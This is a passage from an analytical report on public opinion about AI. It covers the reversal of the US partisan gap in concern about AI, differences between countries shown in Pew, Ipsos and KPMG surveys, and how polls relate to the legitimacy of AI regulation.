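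If risk was the reason, politics should matter only for tasks where a mistake would be serious. Another 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to evaluating jokes. Conservatives trusted it slightly less than liberals did with the consequential tasks (a coefficient of −0.04) and about as much with the rest (−0.01). The difference is tiny, perhaps because the consequential group included scheduling events and recommending a gift. The analysis appears to treat each person's 27 answers as coming from 27 different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

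The third study is more convincing. Castelo and Ward randomly assigned people to rate either a driverless car or a music recommender, and analysed the responses of 502 of them. Conservatism predicted how risky people thought the car was (0.27), but not how risky they thought the music recommender was (0.04).

The last two studies tried to make conservatives more favourable through moral reframing (arguing for something in terms of the audience's own moral values). Some of the 400 participants read that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. This argument appeals to purity, which conservatives tend to value. The others read that AI would make access to good care fairer. Conservatives were about as supportive after the purity argument (an average of 6.76) as after the fairness argument (6.51). Liberals averaged 7.07 after the purity argument and 7.90 after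 the fairness argument. The purity argument narrowed the political gap, but only because liberals liked it less.

Only 54 of those participants counted as conservatives, so Castelo and Ward recruited 200 more and added appeals to tradition and patriotic loyalty. Support averaged 6.23 among readers of the conservative text and 6.26 among readers of the liberal one. A study this size could have missed an effect of 0.2. Since neither study included a group that read no argument, both texts might have raised support equally. Castelo and Ward suggested that the conservative argument might work better from a trusted conservative than from university researchers.

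### How the gap closed

Pew's question about AI in daily life shows the early gap most clearly. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely to feel that way. Both parties grew more concerned over the next two years, and the gap was still 13 points in 2023 (59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the gap had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The gap closed mostly because the Republican share fell by 9 points, while the Democratic share rose by 5.

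Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI causing human extinction in YouGov's 2023 polling, so there was little gap to close. People who disagreed about AI in their daily lives may have had no political reason to disagree about extinction, which neither party had discussed much.

Lawmakers weren't very divided either. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support in both parties for AI legislation, including some regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. But the debates in the three states also suggest support from both parties.

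Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to AI's novelty. A bill about algorithms in insurance pricing could be treated as a technical insurance matter, with academics as witnesses, whereas a bill presented as a matter of policing or racial justice would have revived an old dispute. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. By the time they published, they thought this flexibility was disappearing as lobbying became better organised and proposals more demanding.

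Several studies still found little polarisation in 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which used a national probability panel from 2023 to 2025, found that political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists or scientists in general. Ideology also explained less of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. More Democrats than Republicans favoured federal funding for AI research (54% to 45%), as one might expect from the party that was once more favourable to AI.

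The educational website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people in the same month about 16 possible harms. *Study Report*, by Travis M., concludes that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." Political views did not predict people's overall concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but political views had no comparable link to worry about the other 14 harms.

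That conclusion is a little too strong. The main analysis included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which makes it hard to detect an effect of any one of them. The list also left out the environmental impact of data centres, which later proved to be one of the most partisan subjects in the debate. Travis M. notes that this issue was becoming more prominent during the study.

### The gap in 2026

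By September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every measure with available party figures. The most reliable figures come from the Associated Press and NORC, which surveyed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. In a YouGov poll a few days earlier, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

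| Date | Source | Answer | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% |
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | 42% | 45% |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
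| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Only the repeated Pew and YouGov questions measure change directly. On AI in daily life, most of the change up to 2025 was among Republicans. On extinction, concern rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and fell one point among conservatives. These shifts are independent, and one explanation may not fit both.

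The other rows are harder to compare. The gap seems to grow from 2 points in October 2025 to 24 in September 2026, but "very serious" is a stronger answer than "very or extremely risky". People may also have had more to disagree about once company leaders were calling for a slowdown and the president opposed it. The gap probably widened in those eleven months, but the polls can't show by how much.

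Whatever its cause, the gap is now large. If worry follows a bell curve, the difference between 53% and 29% is about 0.6 standard deviations, slightly more than the difference of about 0.5 between readers of the hopeful and fearful articles in the Georgia State University experiment.

### What Democrats and Republicans still agree on

Much of the disagreement is about how urgent the danger is, and the parties often have similar views on what the government should do. Labow reports that similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults thought human control and protecting workers were very or extremely important, and about half thought the same of innovation.

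According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm, and Republicans to growing the economy and competing with countries such as China. A belief that America is losing doesn't seem to explain why Republicans put more weight on competition, since Democrats were more likely to think China was ahead. In June 2026, 43% of Democrats thought China was ahead in AI and 9% thought the United States was, compared with 30% and 17% of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

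Both parties support regulation in general terms. In 2026 a majority of each said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested support more rigorously by asking 1,202 respondents to also consider the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Many found it persuasive, but majorities of both parties still backed all five regulatory proposals before Congress that the survey covered.

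In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, more than half of the Republicans must have been in favour, even if the 14% who didn't support the standards were all Republicans.

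Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. This low trust matters for the first explanation of the gap, because cues work best when people trust the person giving them.

### Signals from the Trump administration

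Trump's second administration favoured deregulation, building infrastructure and competing with other countries, and it rolled back earlier federal oversight of AI. In September 2026 Trump opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. If such party cues reversed the gap, Republicans should have become less worried after Trump took office, and the parties should differ most on issues where his position is clearest.

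The evidence fits both predictions fairly well. Republican concern about AI in daily life fell between 2023 and June 2025, though some of the fall may have come before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The parties are far apart on the pace of development and on competition, the two subjects Trump was most emphatic about, but close together on protecting workers.

Trust in the government to regulate AI also followed the party in power. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do this effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union, according to Anderson and Bishop. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) again found more scepticism among Democrats in a February 2026 survey, and describes this as a reversal. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used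 appropriately* reports the same pattern, with Republicans divided and most Democrats and independents doubtful. These answers might well reverse again under a Democratic president, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

A politician's cue can also turn the other party's supporters against his position. Some Democrats may have become more wary of AI because Trump was enthusiastic about it, which would help explain why liberals' concern about extinction rose so much. But Trump's second term can't have caused most of the rise in Democrats' concern about AI in daily life between 2021 and 2025, because three-quarters of it had happened by 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

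Even after he rejected a slowdown, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found in May that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but still doubted that the industry should develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

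One reason may be that Republicans were hearing conflicting messages about AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has been a prominent critic of AI companies, so Republicans who want strict rules can find a leader in their party who agrees. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements on AI by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The Institute is a conservative group that opposes rapid, unregulated development, and the statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the result doesn't show whether voters were responding to the speaker or the content.

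### Dislike of technology companies

Castelo and Ward also suggested in 2021 that conservatives might have been suspicious of AI because they disliked the companies best known for developing it. Conservatives often accused these companies, such as Google and Facebook, of hostility to their views. If so, the gap should have reversed when the companies' political reputation did.

In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll, which ranks companies by reputation, Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies, while Republicans' views had improved. Two years earlier, the two parties held similar views of them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

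That timing casts some doubt on the explanation of the original gap, though. In 2023, Pew found Republicans 13 points more concerned about AI than Democrats, only a year before the two parties felt much the same about the companies. Either Republicans' opinions of the companies changed quickly, or something else had made them warier of AI.

This explanation for the reversal is hard to separate from party cues. The administration and the industry wanted many of the same things, so a Democrat who distrusted one had a reason to distrust the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who have come to fear AI will probably think less of the companies that make it. A better test would compare attitudes to the same AI tool when different institutions use it. YouGov came close to this in early 2026 by asking who could be trusted to use technology responsibly. Republicans were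 much more trusting than Democrats of the military (77% to 47%) and the police (71% to 45%), while Democrats were much more trusting of schools (77% to 59%) and news organisations (64% to 36%). Who controls a technology evidently matters to both parties, even when no technology company is mentioned.

### The environment and other older concerns

Democrats may also have become more worried because AI came to be associated with issues they already cared about. Widespread news coverage of data centres' electricity and water use gave people worried about the climate a reason to worry about AI, without any prompting from politicians. If this explanation is right, the party gap should be wide on AI's environmental effects and much narrower on harms with no obvious connection to older party disputes.

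The YouGov survey of early 2026 found roughly that pattern, although it asked about technology in general.

| Concerned about technology's effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75% | 39% | 36 points |
| Economic inequality | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| Discrimination | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| The survival of humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| Moral values | 63% | 75% | −12 points |

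Republicans were more worried than Democrats about moral values, which they have long emphasised. Greater Republican trust in technology would not explain that result. People seem to be judging AI partly by what they already cared about. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes similar findings from about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada, whose beliefs about who would gain and lose from AI tended to match their existing politics. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted to restrict it to save jobs, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt.

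Concern about AI's environmental effects can worsen people's opinions of AI as a whole. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, reading the fearful paragraph did so by about 0.2 standard deviations. If Democrats had accepted such messages and Republicans had ignored them, an effect of that size would explain about a third of the gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the parties in YouGov's September poll. Repeated news might have a larger effect than one paragraph, or the effect might fade before anyone answered a poll.

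Concern about the environment explains the rise in liberals' fear of extinction less well, because power stations and water shortages have little to do with whether people can control advanced AI. A general dislike of AI could make any warning about it more believable, but that dislike would have to be strong enough to raise concern about extinction by 19 points.

### People who changed sides

The average views of liberals and conservatives on AI could move apart without anyone changing their mind about it, if people who feared AI became liberals and people who did not fear it became conservatives. In that case, the same individuals would give the same answers about AI in 2023 and 2026, and only their political labels would change.

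Changes in who identifies as liberal are unlikely to be the main cause of the reversal. Of every 100 liberals in 2023, 42 were concerned about extinction. To reach 61 without anyone changing their mind, at least 19 unconcerned liberals would have to leave and be replaced by 19 concerned people. If 70% of the newcomers and 30% of the leavers were concerned, nearly half the group would have to be replaced. Few people would change sides over AI itself, since few voters ranked it among their top issues.

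A smaller number of people switching parties could still have contributed to the reversal. People switch for reasons that may be related to their feelings about technology, such as age, religion or work. Pew surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so it could check this by grouping them by the party they named in 2023 and seeing whether the gap still reversed.

None of these explanations covers everything. Party cues fit the fall in Republican concern and the disputes over pace and China. Older concerns fit the differences between harms. The rise in liberals' fear of extinction is the hardest to explain and probably had more than one cause.

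### Experiments on party cues

To isolate the effect of a party cue, researchers would describe the same AI policy to everyone, then randomly assign people to hear that Trump supports it, that leading Democrats support it, or nothing about who supports it. No published experiment on AI policy appears to have done this, though a few have come close.

The invented politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no party, and in late 2024 AI hardly featured in party platforms or politicians' social media posts. The politician's statements brought optimists and pessimists closer together, so arguments about AI don't seem to divide people by themselves. That gives some indirect support to the idea that party labels do. But the statements were about jobs, on which the American parties still largely agree. A statement about data centres and the climate might have divided people even without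 a party label.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used a partisan cue about an AI system rather than about a policy. The 2,144 American participants each held a mistaken belief about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had been led to see it as politically biased. A partisan label can therefore change how people respond to an AI system, but the study does not show whether it changes what rules they want for AI.

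The registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is designed to prompt some participants to think about technological change through their economic identity and others through their cultural identity, with a third group for comparison. It has no published results. With 200 to 267 people per group, it would reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 or more, which is larger than many effects in this field. It also doesn't link a policy to a party.

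The missing experiment could distinguish between most of the explanations. If party cues are responsible, adding Trump's name to a policy, without any argument, should make Republicans more favourable to it and Democrats less so. If attitudes toward the companies are responsible, naming a technology executive as the sponsor should divide people even when no politician is involved. If environmental concern is responsible, a promise that a data centre will run on clean power should win over Democrats whoever makes it. If the reversal is mostly due to people switching parties, none of these changes to the wording should alter the gap much.

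## How attitudes differ between countries

South Koreans worry about AI much less than Americans do. In international surveys, people in India and China usually sound more hopeful about it than people in the United States and Britain. The difference is probably real, but some surveys exaggerate it because of whom they reach.

### Three large surveys

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Outside the United States, Pew questioned nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United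 States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

The research company Ipsos, which surveys mostly online, gets more positive results than Pew. *The British reserve* (2026) reports that in Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, an average of 51% said products and services using AI made them excited and 50% said they made them nervous. Respondents could say both, whereas Pew asked which feeling was stronger.

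KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers the widest range of countries. A University of Melbourne team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online research panels between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025), 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, but 58% considered it untrustworthy, a larger share than in a study done before ChatGPT's release. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more excited about it than people in advanced economies.

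Online panels in poorer countries overrepresent educated city dwellers, and the surveys that used them probably missed most of the people who knew least about AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies claimed more AI training and literacy than those in advanced economies. But when Pew interviewed Indians face to face, only 14% had heard a lot about AI, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. In Germany, 51% had heard a lot.

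Suppose 30% of a country's adults resemble its panel members, and 60% of that group are excited about AI, compared with 15% of other adults. The panel result would be 60%, but the national figure would be about 29%.

Pew found Indians much less enthusiastic about AI than they are reputed to be. Only 16% were mainly excited, while 19% were mainly concerned, 39% felt both equally, and 26% gave no answer. Among those who answered, 22% were mainly excited and 26% mainly concerned, compared with 10% and 51% of Americans. Indians seem more hopeful than Americans, but mostly because fewer of them are worried.

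Pew did not survey China, so China's reputation for optimism about AI depends heavily on online panels. In Ipsos' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. If the panel represented only half of Chinese adults, and the other half would have answered as Americans did, the true Chinese figure would be 61%, and poor sampling would account for half of the gap between the two countries.

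AI may also be a bigger concern internationally than American election polls suggest. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Few American voters put AI among their top issues in The Argument's 2026 poll, but voters may expect AI to become a serious problem and still care more about prices now.

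### Twenty economies before ChatGPT

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, tried to explain differences between countries using a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted from December 2019 to March 2020. They drew on diffusion of innovations theory, which holds that people are uncertain about a new technology until awareness, knowledge or trust reduces the uncertainty. On average, 65% of those who chose a side said AI had been good for society, with the highest share in India and the lowest in France.

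Rice and Wu combined people's trust in the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders into a score from 1 to 4. The odds of calling AI good were 1.66 times as high for each extra point. If 60% of one group called AI good, about 71% of otherwise similar people who scored a point higher would do so. The association was similar for people with a better opinion of science's effect on society, and men were more positive than women. How often people saw science news had a much weaker association, with odds only 1.09 times as high for each step on a four-point scale.

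The evidence on awareness and knowledge is weaker than the evidence on trust, because Rice and Wu had no measure of what people knew about AI, only measures of their education and their exposure to science news in general.

Trust, views of science and the other factors Rice and Wu measured explained little of the difference between countries. In the sample for one of their main analyses, 83% of Indians and 58% of Britons called AI good, a gap of 25 points. Adjusting for all these factors reduced the gap to 21 points. Trust predicted opinion within 17 of the 20 economies. The exceptions, India, Taiwan and South Korea, were among the four most positive about AI.

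The table shows some of these results alongside Pew's 2025 figures. The last column is the share of people with some or a lot of trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | AI good for society, 2019–20 | Mainly excited, 2025 | Mainly concerned, 2025 | Trust own country, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 85% | 16% | 19% | 89% |
| South Korea | 78% | 22% | 16% | 55% |
| Japan | 78% | 16% | 28% | 41% |
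| Italy | 70% | 12% | 50% | 37% |
| United States | 56% | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| Britain | 54% | 13% | 39% | 57% |
| France | 43% | 15% | 35% | 47% |

The questions differed, so the table can't show how far opinion moved in any one country, but it does show that some countries changed rank. Italians were 27 points more positive than the French before the pandemic, but by 2025 they were 15 points more likely than the French to be mainly concerned. Lasting cultural traits would not easily explain that reversal. India, South Korea and Japan remained among the more hopeful countries. The share of Americans who were mainly excited had hardly changed a year later, at 9%, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026).

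### Britain's growing unease

British opinion of AI has become more negative. The share of Britons who told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who were excited fell from 37% to 29% between 2025 and 2026. If Ipsos questioned about 770 Britons each time (its average per country in 2025), the margin of error on that 8-point fall would be nearly 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2026, 62% were nervous about AI products, 12 points above the international average.

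Much of the unease is about the economy. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey in which seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impacts, half expected something worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. But Ipsos found that only 22% of Britons expected AI to take their job within five years, compared with an international average of 35%. As in the United States, people's fear for their own jobs doesn't explain the national mood well.

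In September 2026, after a week of the same warnings that Americans heard, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain. The warnings can't fully explain this concern, since worry was already widespread in April. Britons were also becoming more anxious about technology in general, and Ipsos (2026) reported that this anxiety was at record levels in September.

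In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported the same month that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI firms.

In the third wave of the British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between pairs of possible uses of AI that came with different risks and benefits. The AI's purpose generally influenced their choices more than the risks and benefits did. They liked AI that detects cancer or finds people who need financial support, and disliked AI that marks homework or judges whether someone will repay a loan. A risk put people off less when there were clear measures to reduce it.

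This suggests that much of the effect of an optimistic or pessimistic frame can come from the choice of example. Palm and colleagues' hopeful article was about medical diagnosis, which might have appealed to Britons even if described neutrally.

### How Germans reach their views on regulation

People who see AI as a risk may form their views on regulation differently from people who see it as an opportunity. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) studies this using a German government telephone survey from June 2023, with a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over.

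They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help predict one another. The answers with arrows pointing to a given answer are its "parents". The model calculates the probability of a person's whole set of answers by multiplying simpler probabilities:

P(all answers) = P(answer 1 | its parents) × P(answer 2 | its parents) × …

Someone's support for legal requirements on AI might depend on their voting intention and their opinion of the European Union's planned AI law. The computer searched for the dependencies that best fitted the survey data, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey to find which dependencies were stable.

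Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European rules were adequate. Interest in AI and searching for information mainly predicted whether people had heard of the rules. Beliefs were organised more along ideological lines among people who saw AI as a risk, while those who saw it as an opportunity were more technocratic, meaning roughly that they treated regulation as a practical matter.

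If that contrast is right, a pessimist frame might lead people to judge AI laws more by their politics, a side effect that average support for regulation would not reveal. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so the results can't show what happens when someone moves from hope to fear. The two groups also overlapped, because people who saw AI as both a risk and an opportunity counted in each. And the researchers' model assumed that opinions about AI don't influence voting intention, so it could not have found that fear of AI changes people's politics.

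### Why countries differ

Economic prospects could plausibly explain national differences. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers its 2025 survey, reports that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlooks. The British are pessimistic, and only 18% of them expect AI to improve the national economy, which fits this explanation. But people who like AI for other reasons will also tend to expect economic gains from it. Actual economic growth explains the differences less well. Japan's economy has grown slowly for decades, yet only 28% of Japanese people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 48% of Brazilians.

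Trust in government is a better-supported explanation. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, concern about AI tended to be lower where more people trusted their own country to regulate it (correlation −0.51, or −0.42 without India). There are clear exceptions, such as Australia, where 65% trusted their country to regulate AI but 49% were mainly concerned about it. Poushter and colleagues also found that, within countries, people who were enthusiastic about AI tended to trust their country more to regulate it, but the enthusiasm could just as easily have led to the trust as the reverse.

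Trust is also hard to measure. Pew found that 57% of Britons trusted Britain to regulate AI effectively. In an earlier poll, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could handle it. Pew asked about the country and YouGov about governments, and people may feel loyal to their country but have little confidence in its governments.

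Media coverage may matter, but the evidence is thin. Governments that control the press can keep out criticism of AI, which might help explain Chinese optimism. Yet Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have a free press, and in 2019–20 people there were far more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. American newspapers had also printed mostly hopeful stories about AI for years without making their readers hopeful. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare each country's coverage of AI with public opinion there, and general exposure to science news is a poor substitute for measuring that coverage.

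Familiarity with AI seems to relate to attitudes differently within countries than between them. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But countries where more people had heard a lot about AI tended to have more people who were mainly concerned, though this correlation is weak (0.36) and could be chance. Hearing about AI is not the same as using it, but Americans have heard more about AI than Indians have, so these figures give no reason to think Americans are more concerned because they are less familiar with it.

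Finally, people in some countries may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, especially to an interviewer at their door. In Pew's survey, 26% of Indians did not say how they felt, compared with 1% of Americans. Even if all of them were hiding concern, the share of Indians who were concerned would be 45%, still below the American 50%. Face-to-face interviews also don't always produce polite answers, since Brazilians were interviewed in person and were among the most worried. Some Indians could still have said they were excited when they weren't.

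Self-censorship is a more serious possibility in China. Researchers can check for it with a list experiment. People in one group say how many of four harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. People in a second group do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list, such as "AI will harm my country". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it.

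### Messages outside the United States and western Europe

Most of the best-known framing experiments on AI took place in the United States and western Europe, including the German and Italian ones on jobs, so they provide little evidence about framing effects in India or China. The 2020 Australian survey had no control group, so it can't show how framing affects attitudes outside those regions.

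Messages about AI may have different effects in other countries. An Indian who has heard nothing about AI has little to weigh against a new message, so a first article could have a large effect, whether it is hopeful or fearful. In South Korea, where 61% were equally concerned and excited, most people already have reasons on both sides, and a message would mainly change which ones they emphasise. Party cues might also work differently where 89% of people trust their country to regulate AI, because an official warning would come from a source that most of them believe. Repeating Palm and colleagues' experiment in India could test the first prediction, if interviewers read the articles aloud to people who aren't online.

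## What public opinion can and cannot do for legitimate AI governance

Most people tell pollsters they want AI regulated, and campaigners often cite such results as a mandate for the laws they favour. Whether the results support those laws depends on what makes a law legitimate.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

A rule is legitimate in one sense if the people who must live under it accept it as rightful, and in another if it deserves their acceptance. Surveys can measure acceptance, but whether a rule deserves it has to be argued, usually on one of three grounds.

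Supporters of an AI rule may defend its legitimacy on three grounds. The first is that the rule follows what people want, which political scientists call input legitimacy. A law requiring companies to test powerful models before release has this kind of legitimacy if most voters want those tests. The second is that the process was fair and open, which is called throughput legitimacy. If a state legislature passes a law on hiring software after public hearings at which job applicants, employers and software companies all testified, an employer who dislikes the law has more reason to accept it than if a rival's lawyers had drafted the same text in private. The third is that the rule works, which is called output legitimacy. If auditors keep certifying software that rejects qualified older applicants, the law is failing on this ground, even if it is popular and the legislature passed it openly.

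A rule can do well on one ground for legitimacy and badly on another. Polls in 2023 found majority support for a six-month pause in AI development, but the pause might have achieved nothing if nobody could have checked whether companies had stopped. An expert agency that secretly blocked a dangerous model might save many lives, but outsiders could not check whether it had treated the company fairly.

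Polls provide evidence about what people want, but little about whether a legislature listened to everyone affected and almost none about whether an audit will detect a biased program.

### From polls to a mandate

The usual argument from polls to policy has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Large majorities want AI regulated.
2. A democratic government should make the rules that its people want.
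3. So regulators have a mandate to regulate AI.

The first premise is true but limited. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people through online panels in seven countries in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China on a scale from 1 to 7.

Public opinion can't always settle whether a rule for AI is legitimate. A majority might accept police software whose errors fall mostly on a minority, but its approval would not make the software fair. American rules also affect people who can't vote on them, including children and foreigners who use American models. And on technical questions, such as how much computing power should trigger a safety test, most people have no view for a government to follow.

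A mandate is authority that voters give to someone, normally in an election, so polls showing support for AI regulation don't provide one. They support the more modest claims that a government that regulates AI is probably not defying its public, and that a government that refuses to regulate it owes the public an explanation. Neither claim favours one bill over another, because "regulation" could mean a licence for every large model or a code that the companies write for themselves.

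### Which rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg also tested what kind of regulation people want. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Averaging over many choices shows how much each feature adds to an option's appeal.

Participants compared nine pairs of proposals: three pairs on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, through national or international rules written by government authorities or technology firms. Before each set of three, participants read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

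Respondents chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety, 2.9 points more often if the rules were international, and 2.9 points less often if technology firms would write the rules. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, which lowers the figure for safety. When one proposal favoured safety and the other innovation, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

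The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a proposal, in percentage points ("ns" means not statistically significant).

| Country | Safety, not innovation | Firms, not government | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22 | −5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | −6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | −3 | 0 (ns) |
| South Africa | +14 | +3 (ns) | +7 |
| Brazil | +9 | +3 | +5 |
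| India | +3 (ns) | −2 (ns) | +5 |
| China | +1 (ns) | −10 | −4 |

Chinese participants cared much more about having the government in charge than about whether the rules put safety first. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies. Preferences also varied by field, with participants preferring government rules for policing and warfare but having no clear preference between government and company rules for the workplace.

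Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation, self-regulation and national rules, does not match American opinion. The evidence for this is good on safety, since Americans must have chosen safety over innovation about 65% of the time. The mismatch is slight or absent on self-regulation and national rules.

In the same study, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than people with none of these, by 8.5 points, but favoured government rules more strongly. Lawmakers and their advisers mostly belong to the better-off group, so they could easily underestimate how much other people want safety to come first.

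The paper argues that rules matching public preferences are more likely to win compliance, but the experiment measured only preferences. One work it cites for this claim, Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), is mainly about fair procedures. The book suggests that people may obey a rule they dislike if they think the authorities made and enforced it fairly. On that view, a government whose rules match public preferences could still meet resistance if people think its procedures are unfair.

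### Risk, trust and strict rules

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines which people want strict AI rules, using answers from 1,099 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023. It distinguishes weaker policies, which would slow AI development through campaigns or regulation, from stronger ones, which would ban AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

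The table compares simple correlations with adjusted figures. The adjusted figures show the same relationship, measured in standard deviations, among people who were similar in background and in the other attitudes.

| Attitude | Slowdown: correlation | Slowdown: adjusted | Bans: correlation | Bans: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
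| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (ns) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

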